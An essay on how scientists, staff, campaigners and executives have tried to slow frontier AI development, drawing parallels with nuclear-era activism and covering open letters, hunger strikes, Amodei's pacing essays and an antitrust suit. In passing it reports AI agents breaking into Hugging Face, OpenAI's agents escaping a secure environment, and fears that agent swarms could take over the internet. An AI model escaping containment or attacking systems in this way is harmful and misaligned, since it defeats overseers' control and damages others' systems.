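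Scientists had even less influence once the army ran the project. In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. Many people at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee signed it before the military stopped its circulation there, according to the Nuclear Museum. Military officials thought the petition endangered secrecy, since any reader could infer that the bomb was ready to use. President Harry Truman did not see it before the bombing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had once wanted to imprison Szilard.

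Access to leaders was not enough either. Niels Bohr spoke to Winston Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 about international control of atomic energy. Churchill disliked the idea and distrusted Bohr, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure Bohr leaked nothing.

### Scientists who reached Moscow and Washington

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista found stronger evidence of influence in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), his history of scientists and doctors who worked together across the Iron Curtain. In the 1960s American scientists used meetings such as the Pugwash conferences to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defences were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Soviet leaders at first found this absurd, and at a summit in June 1967 the premier, Alexei Kosygin, argued that missile defences saved lives. In 1972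 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

Nuclear testing is Evangelista's other main example. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests without waiting for the United States. Bernard Lown, an American cardiologist and co-founder of an international doctors' movement against nuclear war, urged him to extend the halt. Lown could reach Gorbachev because the movement's Soviet co-founder, Yevgeny Chazov, was a physician to the Soviet leadership. American officials objected that nobody could verify a test ban. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the objection.

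Evangelista argues that the Soviet and American political systems gave scientists different opportunities. In Moscow few outsiders could reach anyone with power over policy, but a leader they convinced could change it quickly. In Washington scientists could talk to many officials and members of Congress, any of whom could help a little, but many others could block a change. China resembles the Soviet Union in this respect, so the few senior Chinese scientists who warn about losing control of AI may have more influence than one would expect of such a small group.

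The scientists who made a difference could get a hearing and knew something that officials didn't. They also proposed something a government could do, such as adding a treaty clause or installing a seismometer. Above all, they found a leader who was already looking for a change. That makes their influence hard to measure, because Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and might have stopped testing anyway. When the United States kept testing, even he gave up unilateral restraint after eighteen months, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

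### Open letters, red lines and hunger strikes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to step in if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July. The letter did make it normal for newspapers and politicians to discuss a pause, though ChatGPT's success would have brought AI to their attention anyway.

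Dario Amodei thinks the letter came too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous AI might behave, so nobody could have made good use of the extra time. This is a fair criticism of a six-month pause, but it is less convincing against the letter's request for regulators and audits, which governments could have used the time to set up and which Amodei now wants.

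At the opening of the UN General Assembly in September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", binding international limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. A few weeks before that deadline, there was no sign of such an agreement. The signatories had suggested examples but left the choice of red lines to governments, which made the call easy to support but also made it easy for governments to delay.

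A month later the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter and more radical statement. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They included five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry, and Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces (Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*). AMSA, the Swedish campaign against the bomb, had protected its reputation by keeping communists out of prominent positions, whereas the organisers of this statement tried to show that people who disagreed about almost everything else could agree about superintelligence.

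The White House was unreceptive. According to Transformer, Michael Kratsios had dismissed existential risk from AI and David Sacks had just accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering". Eleven months later Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed a law against superintelligence. The statement may have made their bill easier to introduce, but they justified the bill by citing the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened after the statement. The bill also has the same problem as the statement, which didn't say who would decide when the science was settled or how to recognise a superintelligence in advance.

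Street protests have been small. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. That August, 60 British politicians made the same complaint in a letter. The letter was easy for them to support because it asked the company to keep its promise.

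In September 2025 a few protesters went further and began hunger strikes. Guido Reichstadter spent about a month on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop developing frontier AI. In London, Michaël Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to promise publicly to stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did too. Neither company agreed. A year later Hassabis publicly supported a call for the leading companies to slow down together, which is close to what Trazzi had asked for. The break-ins by AI agents during the summer explain this change much better than the hunger strikes.

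Protesters against nuclear power and genetically modified crops delayed projects and made them more expensive, whereas a hunger strike costs an AI company almost nothing. It relies on embarrassing people who work there, some of whom were already worried about AI.

### Staff who object

AI workers have scarce skills and can force a company to change course. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google's AI helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, when the military had become a more attractive customer. OpenAI's staff used the same power to restore their leader. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, partly because it did not trust him to be candid with it.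 Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days.

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

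Unusually senior people signed this modest request, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Amodei. The request also fits the conditions that helped Cold War scientists, since verification tools for AI would do the same job as the seismometers in Kazakhstan. The signatories already ran much of the industry, but they wrote that they were turning to a government because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like companies to start designing the tools without waiting for Washington.

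A staff member who objects alone is in a much weaker position. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

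The researchers give a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests. The three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company, and feared that its messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

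Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not specified what the researchers mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone who thinks an outside evaluator needs to know more may interpret a confidentiality rule loosely. Other employees now know that contact with an evaluator can get them fired. The army used a similar argument at Oak Ridge, where the petition did reveal something secret. Employers can cite a rule that protects secrets to silence critics, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose the rule is serving.

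Money discourages dissent too. Many AI researchers own shares that could make them rich, and until 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. A researcher who resigns in protest also loses the access to the newest models and internal test results that made their opinion valuable.

The bargaining power of AI workers may not last. If companies automate AI research, as the signatories of the July statement expect, a walkout by human researchers will slow it much less.

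### From a staff statement to a six-week delay

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. An Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns days before, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei gave two other reasons for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

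Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give a team of outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that the team could check whether the company was keeping its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

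Four days later Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated the phrase "pace the frontier" in a speech, as Soares and Jahangir reported. Amodei had taken it from the staff statement, which his essay links to. The employees' phrase had therefore reached her speech within about seven weeks. That is remarkably fast, and it shows how much a famous chief executive's endorsement can help. But the staff had asked for an American-backed effort to build the tools for slowing down, which von der Leyen could not grant.

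Some of the essay's ideas may also have influenced policy in Washington. The companies that signed the White House accord at the end of September agreed to outside checks on their safety monitoring. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his. But the accord's auditors have less power than the evaluators he described, and the officials who negotiated it were also responding to the summer's break-ins.

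The second essay appeared on 30 November. Its main news, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), was that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

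Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

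The two assessments are compatible, because a six-week delay to its next model could hurt Anthropic a good deal and still hardly slow AI progress. Anthropic may lose customers and prestige, but it has not stopped its research, so its staff can go on improving methods with the models they have. Other companies are also continuing their own work.

Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The forecasters estimate that if this stayed in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law with an initial period of 60 to 90 days. A wait of that length, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement,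 would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, but they suggest that a lasting rule on how companies use their models would achieve far more than postponing one training run.

Companies had slowed down before. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made some temporary pauses earlier in 2026 and from April moved about 150 product engineers to security work. OpenAI paused training for a second time in September after its agents again escaped from a secure environment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed such pauses but told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm that the company would otherwise have started training in November. Its embedded evaluators could help confirm this if they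 are free to publish what they find.

### Does a chief executive count as civil society?

The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI are clearly part of civil society, but Amodei's essays are not, because he runs a business. The staff statement is borderline, because most signatories are employees speaking for themselves, while a few run the companies whose competition they describe as a problem.

Counting Amodei as an activist would also overstate how much campaigners have achieved. Szilard had to persuade someone else to act, whereas Amodei could delay the training run himself. That was a company decision, which he can reverse and which limits no one else in the United States. Only his request for legislation resembles activism, and for that he depends on politicians as much as any other campaigner does.

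An executive can help campaigners most by describing the dangers of AI, because this takes away a politician's excuse for not acting. A minister who wants to restrict AI usually hears from industry that the danger is exaggerated, which is harder to argue when the industry's own leaders have described it. Von der Leyen relied on them for this reason. DuPont gave governments similar help with ozone-damaging gases, though it expected to profit from the replacements.

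### Suspected motives and divided experts

Many people suspect that Amodei expects to profit as well. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's initiative as part of a longer effort to build a story about AI safety that strengthens its market position. The Trump administration made the same accusation when AI companies approached Congress and regulators about an antitrust exemption, calling it "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

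The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford auditors and risk assessments more easily than small ones. But a self-interested proposal can still be good, and lawmakers can exempt small developers from its costs. The waiting period Amodei wants for models significantly more capable than earlier ones would also hurt the market leader, by delaying the company that had just moved ahead. The best evidence of sincerity would be Anthropic's continued support for such a rule when Anthropic stood to lose the most from it.

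Amodei uses recruitment to explain why companies copy one another's safety measures. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in the second essay that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, researchers can influence several employers just by choosing between them. He is not a neutral source, though, and the method works only for practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind.

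Experts also disagree about what should happen. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Other researchers, such as Yann LeCun, have long thought the danger of losing control exaggerated. This disagreement lets politicians who don't want to act cite experts who support their position.

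Nuclear scientists disagreed too. Edward Teller campaigned for bigger bombs while Szilard campaigned for disarmament, and in 1962 Szilard founded the Council for a Livable World to reduce the nuclear danger (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Living Legacy of Council Founder Leo Szilard*, 2015). But after Hiroshima, nobody disputed what the weapon could do. AI experts still argue about how large the danger is, although the break-ins of 2026 have narrowed the argument. The July statement asked only for the ability to slow down, so people with very different forecasts could sign it. However, a government could grant that request in full without slowing anything.

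### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions worse value. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

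Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the suit also uses the July staff statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier. That could frighten employees as well as executives, since a public appeal that staff signed in a personal capacity is now being used as evidence against their employers.

Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and, in his essay, asked the government to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

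The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case. American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as sufficient proof of an agreement, and four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising one another anything. But the suit could discourage coordination even if it fails, because a company's lawyers may advise against discussing a joint slowdown while the case continues.

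The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows down on its own, and they accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation (Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The complaint therefore does not threaten Anthropic's training delay, but a delay by one company achieves little. An agreement among all the companies would achieve more but is legally risky. A law that slowed every company equally would avoid both problems.

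### Would the researchers leave?

Such a law would apply in only one country, and researchers who disliked it could move. Britain and Switzerland would be most at risk of losing researchers, because they have many skilled ones but few of the AI companies' data centres. A country that drove its researchers abroad would lose influence over them, and their work would continue under another country's rules.

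The United States has less to fear from researchers leaving. Those who moved abroad would leave behind most of the leading companies, the investors and a large share of the chips. Many American researchers could not or would not work in China, the obvious place to continue frontier research, and export controls would limit the computing power they could use there. Some researchers might even prefer a country with limits, just as some recruits chose Anthropic for its safety practices.

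Researchers could also leave for a less cautious company in the same country. A company that slows down alone therefore risks losing them, which is another reason why the staff who signed the July statement took their request to a government.
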